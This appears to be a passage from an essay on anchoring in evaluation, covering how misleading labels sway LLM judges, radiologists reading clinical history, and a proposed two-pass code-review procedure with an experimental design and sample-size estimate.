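Considering criteria first helped only when there were no labels. When labels were present, the judges mostly followed them, much as GPT-4.1 was still influenced by an earlier score despite reasoning step by step. Proof before preference almost eliminated the labels' effect, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored perfectly on this test. Tapwal and colleagues do not show that judges using the procedure can still recognise the better summary when one is clearly better. That is the main question for error detection, because a judge that flags almost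 nothing also ignores misleading labels.

Proof before preference is also not quite an independent look. It separates gathering evidence from choosing a winner, but the prompt displayed the labels while the judge wrote its notes. A low rate of revision doesn't show good judgement in general, because the rule against adding evidence would stop a judge from acting on a genuine correction as well as on a meaningless label.

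The flipped-label results are hard to interpret because the main text reports that judges giving plain verdicts hardly followed the misleading labels, while the appendix describes the same judges as strongly anchored. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie about 98% of the time despite the labels, so a cue may matter most when the judge can find some small difference to justify a preference.

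### What the first look can cost

An evaluator who looks without a cue can miss something the cue would have revealed, and may still miss it on a second look. In Berbaum and colleagues' experiment with children's X-rays, readers lost about three quarters of the benefit of a clinical history when they received it after viewing the film.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 faults unaided and 80 after reading correct notes at the start. If correct notes provide only a quarter of that gain when read after an independent look, the reviewer catches 65, which is 15 fewer. Now suppose wrong notes reduce the total to 40 when read at the start, but only to 55 when read after an independent look. The reviewer then catches 15 more faults by looking first. With these numbers, looking first increases the average number of faults caught only if the notes are wrong more than half the time. A reviewer with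 mostly reliable notes would catch more faults by reading them immediately, but the result would no longer count as a separate opinion.

The first verdict can also become an anchor, in Zhang and colleagues' sense of the word. Participants in the gunshot and meal experiments instead seem to have given up their first answers too easily. Perhaps people keep a first verdict when the later evidence is weak and abandon it when someone gives them a ready-made conclusion. To measure the effect of committing to a verdict, researchers could have one group look at the work and record a verdict, and another group look for just as long without recording one. Asking evaluators to list what they noticed, without an overall verdict, might leave them freer to change their minds.

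A team with two evaluators can use both approaches by giving one the notes from the start and never showing them to the other. The first benefits from the cues, and the second is more likely to catch what the notes leave out.

### A two-pass review and how to test it

In the first pass on the change to the shop's discount code, the reviewer would see the code and the shop's discount rules, but not the developer's explanation or the earlier "looks fine". The reviewer needs the rules at this stage because they determine what counts as a fault. The reviewer would list any faults with their line numbers and rate the code from 1 ("certainly sound") to 6 ("certainly faulty"). The system would save this judgement and prevent later edits to it.

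In the second pass, the reviewer reads the notes, checks each claim against the code, and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. They then search again through the parts of the code that the notes don't cover, rate the code again, and explain every change to their rating. The manager receives both ratings. The second rating draws on more information, but only the first is independent of the earlier reviewer's approval.

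A team can test this procedure by planting faults and writing notes that cover some of them. The team needs at least five kinds of item to separate the possible effects.

| Code at the planted or chosen place | What the notes say about it | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correctly criticise it | Whether the notes help |
| Faulty | Call it safe | Over-reliance on reassurance |
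| Faulty | Nothing | Narrowed search |
| Sound | Criticise it | False alarms caused by the notes |
| Sound | Nothing | Ordinary false alarms |

The team would randomly assign reviewers to four groups. One would review the code once without notes, one would have the notes from the start, and one would follow the two-pass procedure. The fourth would make two passes without notes, because the extra time alone could help reviewers find more faults.

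If reviewers given notes from the start catch more of the faults mentioned in the notes but fewer of the others than reviewers without notes, the notes have narrowed their search. If the two-pass group catches the unmentioned faults but fewer of the mentioned ones than the group given notes from the start, the notes came too late. Comparing the two-pass group's ratings before and after reading the notes shows how many right judgements reviewers abandoned and how many wrong ones they corrected. The team can also use the ratings to compare areas under the ROC curve, which helps distinguish better detection from a general increase in suspicion.

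Such a test needs about 390 chances to catch a fault in each group to have the usual 80% probability of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%. It needs more if the same few reviewers or programs supply most of the data. Each condition in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues had only about 96 such chances.
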